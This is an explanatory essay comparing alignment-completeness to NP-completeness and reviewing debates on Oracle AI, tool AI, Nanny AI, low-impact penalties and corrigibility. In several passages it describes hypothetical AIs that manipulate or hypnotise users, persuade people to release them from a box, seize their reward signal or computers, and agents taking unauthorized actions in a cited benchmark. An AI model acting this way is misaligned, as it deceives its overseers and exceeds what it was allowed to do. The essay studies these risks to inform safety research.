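# Alignment-completeness: whether solving one part of AI alignment would solve all of it

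## What NP-complete, AI-complete and alignment-complete mean

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match those of the people they serve. Some writers on AI safety call particular parts of this problem "alignment-complete", meaning that each is as hard as the whole and that solving it would also solve the rest. The term derives from "NP-complete", used since the 1970s in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. AI researchers adapted it to "AI-complete" in the 1980s, and from 2008 writers on AI safety adapted it again, at first as "FAI-complete", for "Friendly AI".

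In complexity theory, calling a problem complete requires a proof, and thousands of such proofs exist. "AI-complete" and "alignment-complete" are looser terms that keep only part of the original meaning.

### P and NP

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from its instances. Sudoku on boards of every size is a problem, and one particular board is an instance of it. Theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve an instance grows with its size, n. They call an algorithm efficient, and say it runs in polynomial time, if its step count stays below some fixed power of n. An algorithm that takes about n² steps meets this definition, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first computation in ten microseconds and the second in roughly forty trillion years.

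Polynomial time is a crude standard for efficiency. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that an algorithm with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient and be useless. He defends the standard mainly on its record, since polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be the practical ones. It also has a technical advantage, which is that a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall.

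P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. (Strictly, both classes contain yes-or-no questions, such as "does this board have a solution?") The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", as Aaronson points out. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling the question, which was still open in early December 2026. Nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the classes differ.

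The example from here on is 3-SAT, an NP problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula built from variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true, in which case the formula is called satisfiable. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick.

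### Reductions and their direction

Problem A reduces to problem B if there is a procedure, called a reduction, that turns any solution of B into a solution of A with a bounded amount of extra work. Finding the median of a list of numbers reduces to sorting the list, because once the list is sorted, the median is the middle entry. Sorting is therefore at least as hard as finding the median, apart from the small amount of work needed to read off that entry.

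The direction of a reduction confuses nearly everybody at first. "A reduces to B" means that B is at least as hard as A, though it sounds as if B were the smaller problem. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore reduces a problem already known to be hard *to* the new one. Mount (2025) interrupts a proof in *NP-Completeness*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, to warn students about this confusion.

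His proof concerns the independent set problem. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by lines, called edges. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. An instance of the problem consists of a graph and a number k, and the question is whether the graph contains an independent set of k vertices. Mount illustrates this with a host who wants to invite k friends to a party, all of whom get along. The vertices are the host's friends, and the edges join those who do not get along.

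Logical formulas and party invitations do not look alike, but 3-SAT reduces to independent set. Iozzi and Trevisan (2023), in *Handout NP2*, work the reduction through on a formula with three clauses:

(x1 or not-x5 or not-x3) and (not-x1 or x3 or x4) and (x3 or x2 or x4)

In the construction, each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are labeled with the clause's three literals. An edge also joins any two vertices in different triangles whose labels contradict each other, such as x1 and not-x1. Here that gives nine vertices and nine triangle edges, plus three edges between contradictory labels: x1 in the first triangle to not-x1 in the second, and not-x3 in the first to x3 in each of the other two. The value of k is the number of clauses, which is three.

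This graph has an independent set of three vertices exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The proof has two directions. The first starts with a satisfying assignment, such as x1 and x3 true and the other variables false. Every clause contains at least one true literal, so we can pick one from each triangle, x1 from the first and x3 from the second and third. No edge joins any two of these vertices, because they lie in different triangles and two true literals cannot contradict each other.

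Conversely, any independent set of three vertices gives values that make the formula true. The set must contain exactly one vertex from each triangle, since the corners of a triangle are all joined. If the set is not-x5, not-x1 and x4, setting x5 and x1 to false and x4 to true makes all three literals true. These settings can't conflict, because the construction put an edge between every contradictory pair. Each clause then has a true literal, so the formula is true whatever values x2 and x3 take.

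An example with a "no" answer needs more than three clauses, because a clause with three different variables fails for only one assignment in eight. The eight clauses that cover all the ways of negating or not negating x1, x2 and x3 are enough. Every assignment breaks exactly one of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The corresponding graph has 24 vertices, and its largest independent set has seven, one short of the eight required. Iozzi and Trevisan also prove the slightly stronger fact that the size of the largest independent set always equals the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, which is seven here.

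Translating the formula into a graph is quick for a computer. A formula with 1,000 clauses gives 3,000 vertices and about 4.5 million pairs to compare. The translation is also done without finding out whether the formula is satisfiable, and Mount treats any reduction that depends on a guess about the answer as a probable mistake. The definition of a reduction has to limit the time the translation takes. With unlimited time, the translator could solve the formula and then draw a graph with an obvious yes or no answer. That would link 3-SAT to independent set without showing how hard independent set is, because all the work would have happened before the graph existed. The extra work that a reduction is allowed to add is its overhead, and in the theory of NP the limit on overhead is polynomial time.

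### Hardness, membership and completeness

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it is also in NP. A completeness claim therefore requires separate proofs of hardness and membership.

It is easy to show that independent set is in NP, because a program can check every pair of k given vertices and confirm that no edge joins them. Proving that it is NP-hard seems to require infinitely many reductions, one from each problem in NP. Stephen Cook removed that obstacle in 1971 by proving that satisfiability is NP-complete. Every problem in NP has a program that checks proposed solutions in polynomial time. Running that program on a given instance is a long series of operations in logic circuits, which a logical formula can describe, with variables for the bits of the unknown solution. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some solution passes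 the check. Mount calls the formula "insanely long", but its length is still polynomial.

After Cook, researchers could prove a problem in NP complete by reducing just one known NP-complete problem to it. If every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, and 3-SAT reduces to independent set, then every problem in NP reduces to independent set. Richard Karp used this in 1972 to prove a batch of further problems complete, and thousands more have followed. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them, and a proof that any one of them has no such algorithm would show that none has.

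A problem can be NP-hard without being in NP. One example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. 3-SAT can be reduced to it by writing a program that tries every assignment in turn, stops if it finds one that satisfies the formula, and otherwise loops for ever. This program halts exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the halting problem is NP-hard. But no algorithm, however slow, solves the halting problem in general, so it is outside NP and therefore not NP-complete.

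A problem can also be difficult without being complete. If P and NP differ, then some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete, and Aaronson gives factoring large integers as a candidate. No one knows a fast way to factor on an ordinary computer, but there is strong evidence that finding one would not give fast ways to solve every problem in NP. Long failure to solve a problem is therefore poor evidence that it is complete.

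### One query or many

The reduction from 3-SAT to independent set turns one formula into one graph, and the answer for the graph is the answer for the formula. This is a many-one reduction, the kind that the standard definition of NP-completeness requires. A Turing reduction is more permissive. It allows a program for A to query an oracle for B, an imagined black box that correctly answers any instance of B, as many times as polynomial time permits. The program can base each query on earlier answers and process the results in any way.

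The nine-vertex graph shows the difference. Suppose an oracle reports only whether a graph has an independent set of a given size, and someone wants the set itself, which a single yes-or-no answer cannot identify. The first query confirms that a set of three exists. The person then deletes each vertex in turn and asks again, leaving it out if the answer is still yes and restoring it if the answer is no. In the first triangle, x1 and then not-x5 can be dropped, but not-x3 has to stay because the triangle would otherwise be empty. Only x4 remains in each of the other two triangles. After ten queries, the three remaining vertices, not-x3, x4 and x4, give a satisfying assignment: x3 false, x4 true and the rest free.

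Nobody knows whether the looser kind of reduction would enlarge the set of NP-complete problems. The looser kind suits the argument about alignment, because anyone who could build a safe AI of some limited sort would presumably use it repeatedly, on many different questions, to work towards the larger goal.

### AI-complete

"AI-complete" began as laboratory slang modelled on "NP-complete". Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, an MIT paper on using AI in international relations, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term. Mallery's footnote defines an AI-complete problem as one as difficult as "the central AI problem, i.e. making computers as intelligent as people". Programs of the day could analyze political texts by counting words and noting which ones occurred together, but Mallery considered real understanding of a text AI-complete and therefore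 possibly a long way off. Erik Mueller had already used the term in a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation, describing daydreaming as another AI-complete problem and claiming that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others.

Eric Raymond's Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, added the term *AI-complete* in 1991. The 2003 version defines AI-complete problems as those whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, or in other words, problems that are "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and using language as well as a human does. Both look like modules that an engineer could build separately, but according to the entry, every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

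The reasoning behind such verdicts somewhat resembles Cook's. Take the sentence "She put the vase on the table and it broke." A translator into French must choose a masculine pronoun for the vase or a feminine one for the table, which requires knowing which of the two breaks more easily. Someone can write a sentence like this around almost any fact about the world, just as Cook could write a formula for any checking program. Perfect translation would then seem to need all the knowledge that people have. However, nobody who called problems AI-complete in the 1980s had defined the class of AI problems, set a limit on overhead or ruled out an easier way to produce good translations. Researchers have since tried to supply definitions, some of them with humans as the oracle. But the *AI-complete* page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on AI alignment appears, says that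 people mostly use the word to convey how difficult a problem is.

Mueller's remark and the Jargon File entry draw opposite lessons from the same supposed equivalence between problems. Mueller's is a promise that solving one problem would solve all the others, while the Jargon File's is a warning to avoid such problems. Both lessons have carried over into the debate about alignment.

### The whole of alignment and its parts

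In this debate, solving all of alignment means achieving full value alignment, which is building an AI that pursues everything people value without needing further correction. This requires working out what people value, including things no one has managed to write down, and engineering an AI to pursue it. Some writers use "alignment" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants even when it is mistaken about what that is. An AI could be aligned in that narrow sense and still fall well short of full value alignment.

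A minimal target is a goal meant to make an AI safe without requiring full value alignment. It is appealing because designers might reach it without first settling what a good future looks like. One example is low impact, where an AI does its task while changing little else, but most of the debate has been about corrigibility and honesty.

An AI is corrigible if it lets its principals correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and does not deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. Its principals are the people or groups it takes instructions and corrections from. A corrigible AI might have badly mistaken goals, and its safety comes from its principals' power to notice and fix them.

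An honest AI reports what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs, though its own beliefs can be wrong. Honesty does not directly limit what the AI wants, so an honest AI could have dangerous plans, but it would describe them truthfully if someone asked.

A problem is alignment-hard if solving it would yield full value alignment at acceptable overhead, which here includes research effort and human judgement as well as computing time. It is alignment-complete if it also belongs to the class of alignment problems. As with 3-SAT, the direction of the reduction matters. A fully aligned AI would be honest wherever people value honesty, but this suggests at most that honesty is no harder than full value alignment. Showing that honesty is alignment-complete would require a way to turn a method for building honest AIs into a method for building an AI that pursues everything people value.

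The alignment-completeness claim is that anyone who could solve one of these smaller problems could, with acceptable extra work, solve all of alignment. People draw two conclusions from it. The discouraging one is that aiming for a smaller target such as corrigibility or honesty, instead of full value alignment, would save at most that extra work. The encouraging one is that solving any one of the problems would be enough, so researchers could choose whichever looks most approachable. Both conclusions follow if the claim is true, just as a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, or a proof that none exists, would settle whether independent set has one.

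## The view that any safe superintelligence requires solving all of alignment

The completeness claim grew out of arguments over a proposal called Oracle AI, a superintelligence (a system far better at thinking than people are) that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People were already arguing about the idea in December 2005, when a member of the SL4 mailing list suggested in the thread *Re: Passive AI* that cautious researchers would probably reduce the overall risk by building one in secret.

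In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently general Oracle AI, a machine that only talks, would have to meet the same standard as a full Friendly AI. That standard is "full coverage" of human values, which is what full value alignment means here. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was rejecting the appealing idea that such a machine would seem to need no values.

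### Why an Oracle AI would need human values

Yudkowsky argues that an Oracle AI would need goals "in order to decide how to think", although people who propose one usually begin by saying it wouldn't need any. To give superintelligent answers, a system has to choose what to learn, extract what is useful from its data, find a good answer among an enormous number of possible responses and, in his picture, improve its own code. None of this happens by chance, so something in the system has to steer it towards a very narrow target. He thinks people miss this because answering a question doesn't feel to them like pursuing a goal. When someone looks at a watch and says "7:30", the answer seems effortless, but it depends on a highly developed brain and on a watch that the person worked to buy.

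An AI with the goal of answering questions can go wrong. Yudkowsky imagines one that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions, because those are quick to answer. In the LessWrong page's version, the AI turns everything outside its box into computing hardware to improve its accuracy, killing all life in the process. Both examples assume that the AI has preferences about the state of the world, but the argument about thinking shows only that it must search hard for good answers. A chess program searches millions of positions for a good move and has no preferences about anything off the board. The main disagreement is still whether a superintelligence could also search without having preferences about the world.

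Yudkowsky next argues that a Friendly AI acting in the world would foresee the results of its plans and drop the ones people would regret, whereas an Oracle AI leaves that job to its users. Suppose they ask how to stop a crop disease and receive the design of a microbe that will also ruin the soil in ten years. They will find out in time only if they think to ask, or if the AI knows that they would mind and warns them. Asking for a list of every side effect doesn't help much, because the list would be endless, and choosing which items are worth reading requires a sense of what people care about.

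Yudkowsky doubts that people could manage an Oracle AI by themselves, since they already struggle with the technologies they invent unaided. He compares them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could never have designed. If the AI knew which questions people should ask, he sees no reason for it to wait for them to ask. This is a good case that a safe Oracle AI needs some grasp of human values, but he doesn't say how much, and a rough grasp might be enough for most questions.

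Defenders of the idea then tend to suggest sealing the computer off, so that it can affect the world only by talking to people. Yudkowsky answers that people are a security hole, and points to role-playing experiments in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. The fallback is to make isolation part of the AI's goal. In the version he discusses, the AI's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, gives minus infinity to any effect on the world except through answers.

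No computer can meet that condition. Electrons move through its circuits, and the gravity of its spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by something like the width of a neutron. Such shifts can grow, as in the example of the butterfly that sets off a hurricane. Every action the AI could take therefore scores minus infinity, and the goal gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Making forbidden effects unlikely doesn't help, because if an action has any probability p above zero of causing one, its expected score contains p × (−∞), which is still −∞.

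Ignoring small effects doesn't fix the rule, because a shift of one neutron's width can eventually lead to a hurricane. The designers would have to specify which effects count, and that depends on what people care about. The exception for answers has the same problem. It has to cover answers to the programmers' questions, "the way the programmers meant them", and none of these is a physical category. A superintelligence might categorize the world quite differently from the people writing the rule. Yudkowsky admits that the proposal he picked is silly, though people had actually suggested it to him. The example rules out a goal of zero effects but not the milder goal of low impact.

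Yudkowsky writes, by analogy with AI-complete problems, that an Oracle AI "must be FAI-complete" if a user can type in the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" The user could run the code it returned and would then have a Friendly AI. In complexity theory terms, building a Friendly AI would reduce to building this Oracle AI, with one query and almost no overhead, provided that the answer is correct in the sense of "right" that the user had in mind. The argument doesn't cover an Oracle AI that could only reply "I don't know."

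Yudkowsky writes, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle," but calls giving it the intended goal "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". This is weaker than calling it FAI-complete, since a problem can belong to Friendly AI research without containing all of it. A stronger claim appears in a comment under the post, evidently also his. The writer says he goes back to the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thinks it might be important, and asks how much safety it would provide. He calls the result a "Friendly Oracle AI" because, he argues, building one skips none of the theoretical work.

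### From Oracle AIs to every safe design

Yudkowsky also argued more generally that clever ways around the hard parts of Friendly AI tend to run into the same problem later, "concealed in Step 2 of the proposal". Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, applied a similar test to a family of designs in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), which he based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey. He separated AIs whose goal is to answer questions, which he called True Oracle AIs, from systems that have no goals and work like very powerful calculators.

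He considers True Oracle AIs FAI-complete. Such an AI could improve its answers, or its score for answering, by seizing computers, threatening people, tricking users into asking easy questions, hypnotizing them into reporting satisfaction or simplifying the world until it was easy to predict. The designers would have to forbid each of these, and he thinks the list is virtually endless. He concludes that the goal must contain a full specification of human values, and that anyone who could write it could build a Friendly AI instead. The list shows that a carelessly written goal would be dangerous, but not that a safe goal must include all of human values. A commenter on the post objected similarly that nobody had ruled out some combination of physical confinement and limited motivation.

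The systems without goals come in three types. An Advisor takes in data about the world and computes what its users should do. Muehlhauser calls it FAI-complete, because its designers would need a complete formal statement of human values, or a formal method for finding one, along with a full theory of how to choose actions.

A Question-Answerer takes any question, so users can ask it what they ought to do. If it can answer such questions correctly, it is as hard to build as an Advisor. If it can't, Muehlhauser considers many of its answers "radically unsafe", because what counts as a safe course of action depends on human values. The machine might manipulate its users, or it might give them knowledge that they misuse or misunderstand. People already face the second danger with new drugs and engineered microbes, and they limit it by testing. A system without goals would have no reason to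 manipulate anyone, so it would pose only the second danger, though possibly on a much larger scale.

A Predictor takes in data and gives probabilities for future data. Muehlhauser worries that its forecasts affect the events they predict. If a trusted Predictor announces that a bank will fail, depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of it. A Predictor that could model its own influence would favor forecasts that make themselves come true, which amounts to having a goal. He sees no clear general way to prevent this without drastically limiting the Predictor's power.

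So he concludes only that the Predictor is unsafe. That isn't a completeness claim, because his argument doesn't show that a safe Predictor could be turned into a Friendly AI. If the fault can be repaired without a theory of human values, building a safe Predictor is a smaller problem than building a Friendly AI. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* compares some possible repairs. In one, the system predicts what would happen if its prediction had no influence. In another, it is "myopic" and considers only the outcome of the current episode. Forecasts from the first kind of system become less useful as people come to depend on it, because they describe a world without it.

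The broadest form of the view appears in LessWrong's wiki entry on FAI-completeness. It defines a problem as FAI-complete "if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI" and attributes to MIRI the position that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete. One of its examples is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposed "Nanny AI", a moderately superhuman system that would prevent anyone from building more advanced AI, either forever or until people understood the subject better. Its designers would have to decide how it could acceptably detect and stop dangerous projects, and how much freedom to leave everyone else. According to the entry, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that building a Nanny AI could require solving all the problems of Friendly AI.

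Editors later softened that passage, according to the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Fai-Complete* page. In an early version, Muehlhauser and Salamon had "noticed" that a Nanny AI is FAI-complete, and building one "would" require solving the problems of Friendly AI. The editors changed "noticed" to "argued" and "would" to "could". With "could", the claim is only that a Nanny AI might be as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

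The strength of the general claim also depends on what "Friendly" means. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses "Friendliness" as shorthand for whatever constraints keep a superintelligence from harming people, deliberately or by accident. Every safe superintelligence is Friendly under that definition, so the claim that building one requires Friendly AI is trivially true. The claim could easily be false under Yudkowsky's much more demanding standard of full coverage. For example, someone might trust an AI to cure diseases but not to decide what kind of world people should live in.

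It is unclear who first replaced "FAI-complete" with "alignment-complete".

### Tool AI and the answers to it

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why he did not recommend donating to the institute. One reason was that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like it can change the settings and try again. The program has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

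Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent whenever they can separate the two steps, which he thinks is possible in nearly all modern software. A tool has no instruction to make P large in the real world, so he considers it a category error to say that it "wants" something. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why.

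He agreed with Yudkowsky's side that an AI with a utility function that made it "wish" to answer questions helpfully would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly AI, but he argued that a tool has no such function. He also expected a tool with general intelligence to be so useful for working out how to build a Friendly AI that it could make all the earlier theory irrelevant. This resembles a reduction of Friendly AI to tool AI, with a lot of human review and experiment as overhead. He preferred that route because people could correct mistakes along the way. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched on a supposedly Friendly AI that 100 leading experts had checked only on paper.

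After reading a draft, Muehlhauser commented that the institute had not yet clearly addressed the part about tool AI in writing. Yudkowsky then did so in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He treats a tool AI as an Oracle AI that makes plans, and argues that its builders would still need specialists in Friendly AI. Those specialists study a design and notice, for instance, that the AI will try to seize control of its own reward signal, or that it doesn't understand that it is part of the world and may drop an anvil on its own head. In his view, the same skills are needed whether the system acts or only plans. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* lists among his main points that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously the way people should or will develop general AI.

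The difficulty is mostly in Karnofsky's first step. A program that searches a vast space of plans for the highest score may pick one that scores well because of how people will react to reading it. The second step isn't simple either. The FAI-complete entry points out that a tool has to decide how many resources to use and how to present a very complex result accurately and understandably, and that it could get these choices catastrophically wrong. This suggests that a powerful tool would need serious safety work, including some of the work that a Friendly AI needs. The entry concludes that the tool must be FAI-complete, but that would require showing that it needs all of that work.

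The essayist Gwern objects on other grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects AIs that act to be more intelligent and efficient than AIs that only give advice, so people will have strong reasons to build agents. Developers have since built systems that write and run code and operate websites with little supervision. Karnofsky had already considered a similar objection, that teams racing for power would choose agents, and replied that teams in such a hurry would be unlikely to stop and apply a theory of Friendliness either. Both objections are about what people will choose to build, and a tool could still be easier to make safe than an agent even if nobody wanted it.

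### Whether some designs are easier than others

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling an Oracle AI in more detail than either side had. They considered physical confinement, methods of measuring accuracy, psychological weaknesses in users that the AI could exploit, and the problem of programming it to only answer questions. They concluded that an Oracle AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". The LessWrong page on Oracle AIs makes the slightly stronger claim that they are "probably" safer.

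An Oracle AI could be safer without being any easier to get right. If its values contain a mistake, people still decide whether to act on its answers, and they may catch a bad plan that a free agent would have carried out. That would be a good reason to prefer an Oracle AI even if a perfect one were as hard to build as a perfect Friendly AI. The FAI-complete entry adds a related caveat that even if tool AIs are FAI-complete, a "fully free" Friendly AI that acts on its own need not be easier to create than the alternatives. Muehlhauser's remark that anyone able to build a safe True Oracle AI could build a Friendly AI "instead" makes the Oracle AI seem pointless, and the caveat usefully corrects that impression.

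Arbital is a later wiki on which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material about alignment. Its page *Strategic AGI typology* calls autonomous AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI meant neither to need nor to accept further direction, "the hardest possible class of Friendly AI to build". The page lists it separately from Oracle AIs and from task-directed AGI, which pursues limited goals that a user sets one after another. Its advantage is that it carries the least moral hazard, since nobody controls it and could use it for selfish ends. It would be hardest to build because it has to have everything right from the start, whereas the user of a task-directed system decides which tasks are worth doing and can stop after a bad result.

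The ranking can be reconciled with completeness. NP-complete problems aren't all equally hard in practice, since a reduction can turn a small instance of one into a much larger instance of another. Similarly, autonomous AGI can be the hardest class while a safe Oracle AI is still FAI-complete, provided that the work of getting from the Oracle to the AGI falls within the permitted overhead. Complexity theorists fix this limit before starting a proof, but none of the writers who called these designs FAI-complete said how much additional research or human judgement they would allow.

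Without a limit on how much work may remain, completeness is compatible with almost any ranking. If little work remains, choosing an Oracle AI over an autonomous one avoids little work. If the remaining work includes most of finding out what people value, the Oracle AI avoids a great deal, and calling it "complete" would hide that advantage. Arbital seems to lean towards the second possibility, since it calls autonomous AGI the hardest possible class and not just another form of the same problem.

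Arbital's *Oracle* page also mentions a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. This design is hard to fit under a claim about *any* safe superintelligence. According to the page, people might be able to build it safely, though the page identifies no way "to use that capability to save the world". Such a system could far surpass every human mathematician, yet nobody could ask it for the code of an AI that does the right thing. Someone who holds that all safe superintelligence is FAI-complete would have to exclude it as too narrow, and would then need to say how general a system has to be before the claim applies.

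## The view that a limited target needs only part of human values

A machine that only checks proofs is safe partly because it does so little. Most people who propose a limited AI want more from it, such as useful work in the world with few side effects. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that this kind of AI needs some human values but not all of them. He came to this view mainly because his own attempts to define minimal targets in abstract terms had failed. One of those attempts was the design for a low-impact AI in Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015).

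### How a low-impact AI would work

Some goals are harmless in a weak AI and dangerous in a very powerful one. A powerful spam filter, for instance, could meet its goal by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, Armstrong and Levinstein give it the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The task score is capped but the penalty is not, so that the AI can't make up for a huge change with a huge gain on its task.

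They measure change against a world in which the AI never turned on. The signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how the future would look in each case, and R depends on the difference.

The two futures always differ at least slightly, as Yudkowsky's example of the spinning hard drive showed. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group possible worlds by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same group if every variable has the same value in both. If V stands for one combination of values, the penalty is

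R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. They want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

This design requires much less than Friendly AI does. Nobody has to define human welfare, or even define the variables precisely, since "the stock exchange" can just mean the signal on a particular wire. But people still have to choose which variables to include and how finely to divide each one's range. They can't include the AI's own electricity use, because it changes whenever the AI runs, but they can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to notice.

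Another version of the penalty relies more explicitly on human values. It defines R as the largest expected difference that the AI makes to any utility function in a large set, which should cover more or less everything people may care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could pick the functions, which would require it to know what people care about.

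Judgement is also needed when people want the AI to achieve something. Armstrong and Levinstein consider it unsafe to use the obvious method of starting with a very high μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI acts. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous on the next, and there may be no safe setting in between.

Their alternative is to exempt from the impact penalty the particular benefit people want, which they think is easier to define than the harms. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI is penalized only for the impact it would have if the other were off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate would change almost nothing. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can detect that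 the other is on.

### Vases and air currents

By 2019 Armstrong had concluded that no purely formal definition of low impact would work. He mentions a paper that measures impact by whether an AI preserves vases and avoids irreversible changes. He points out that every change is irreversible according to the second law of thermodynamics. A robot can't restore the exact air currents in a room any more than it can restore a smashed vase, so he asks why it should protect the vase and not the currents.

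Some invented numbers show how much depends on the answer. A robot has to carry a box across a room. The short route scores 10 and smashes a vase. The long route scores 9 and spares the vase, but is more likely to change the pattern of air currents, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.2. Standing still scores 0. With μ set to 5, the values of U are:

| | Only the vase counts | Only the air counts | Every particle counts |
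|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 | 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 9 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Long route | 9 − 5 × 0 = 9 | 9 − 5 × 0.8 = 5 | 9 − 5 × 1 = 4 |
| Standing still | 0 − 5 × 0 = 0 | 0 − 5 × 0 = 0 | 0 − 5 × 1 = −5 |

The robot walks around the vase only if someone has specified that vases count and air doesn't. The last column shows what happens when the designers don't choose what counts. Every option, even standing still, is certain to disturb some particles, because a running robot warms the air around it. The penalty is therefore the same for all three options, and the robot smashes the vase whatever the value of μ.

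Armstrong's other example is an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. Its developers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. A usable definition of low impact has to separate those two possibilities. But one possible utility function gives 100 points if the room has no yellow light during a particular hour and an astronomically negative score if it has one. By that function, starting the war is the low-impact choice.

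An AI that had to be low-impact by every possible utility function could do nothing, because for any difference an action makes, some function depends only on that difference. Rescaling all the functions to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because switching on a light would then change some function's value by the maximum of 1, just as starting a war would. Someone has to exclude the silly functions, which requires a view about what people care about. Armstrong says the same about corrigibility, Oracle AIs and tool AIs, since all of them require a line between safe and dangerous behavior.

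Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, has the best evidence against this argument. His method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. A nuclear war would ruin its ability to pursue nearly all of them, while a yellow light would affect very few. Turner thinks an agent may be able to avoid side effects in the short term just by preserving its ability to optimize a single random reward function. A commenter on Armstrong's post likewise objected that Armstrong had confused a large effect on utility with a large effect on attainable utility.

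So a rule that doesn't include human values can prevent a good deal of damage. But this method protects only "the agent's own options", as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts it. A robot could lock its owner out of the house without losing any of its options. Protecting the owner's options as well means deciding which of them matter, which raises Armstrong's question again.

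### How much people agree about the part that is needed

Armstrong also claims that specifying this part is "strictly easier" than writing a friendly utility function. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about what a low-impact or corrigible agent should do. A socialist and a libertarian can both accept that a robot should not smash vases needlessly and can ignore the air currents it causes, so its designers don't need to settle the pair's other moral disagreements.

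They do need fragments that Armstrong elsewhere calls partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes these as simple statements that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. For example, a person can say that a vase is better whole than broken without ranking all possible worlds.

Armstrong gives no data on how far people agree, but recent tests of AI agents provide a little. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models took an unauthorized action in 15.2 percent of runs. Asked to reply to a client's complaint, for example, four of them also added a comment to an internal ticket. Three people judged 106 possible actions without knowing how the benchmark classified them. They reached a clear majority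 on 78, and the majority view matched the benchmark's classification on 72 of those.

That leaves 28 actions without a clear majority, even though the study covered only uncontroversial office work. I expect the shared part of human values to have unclear boundaries even when its central cases are clear. The study also didn't compare these judgments with moral ones, so it supports Armstrong's claim that people agree a lot about limited agents, but not that they agree more about them than about morality.

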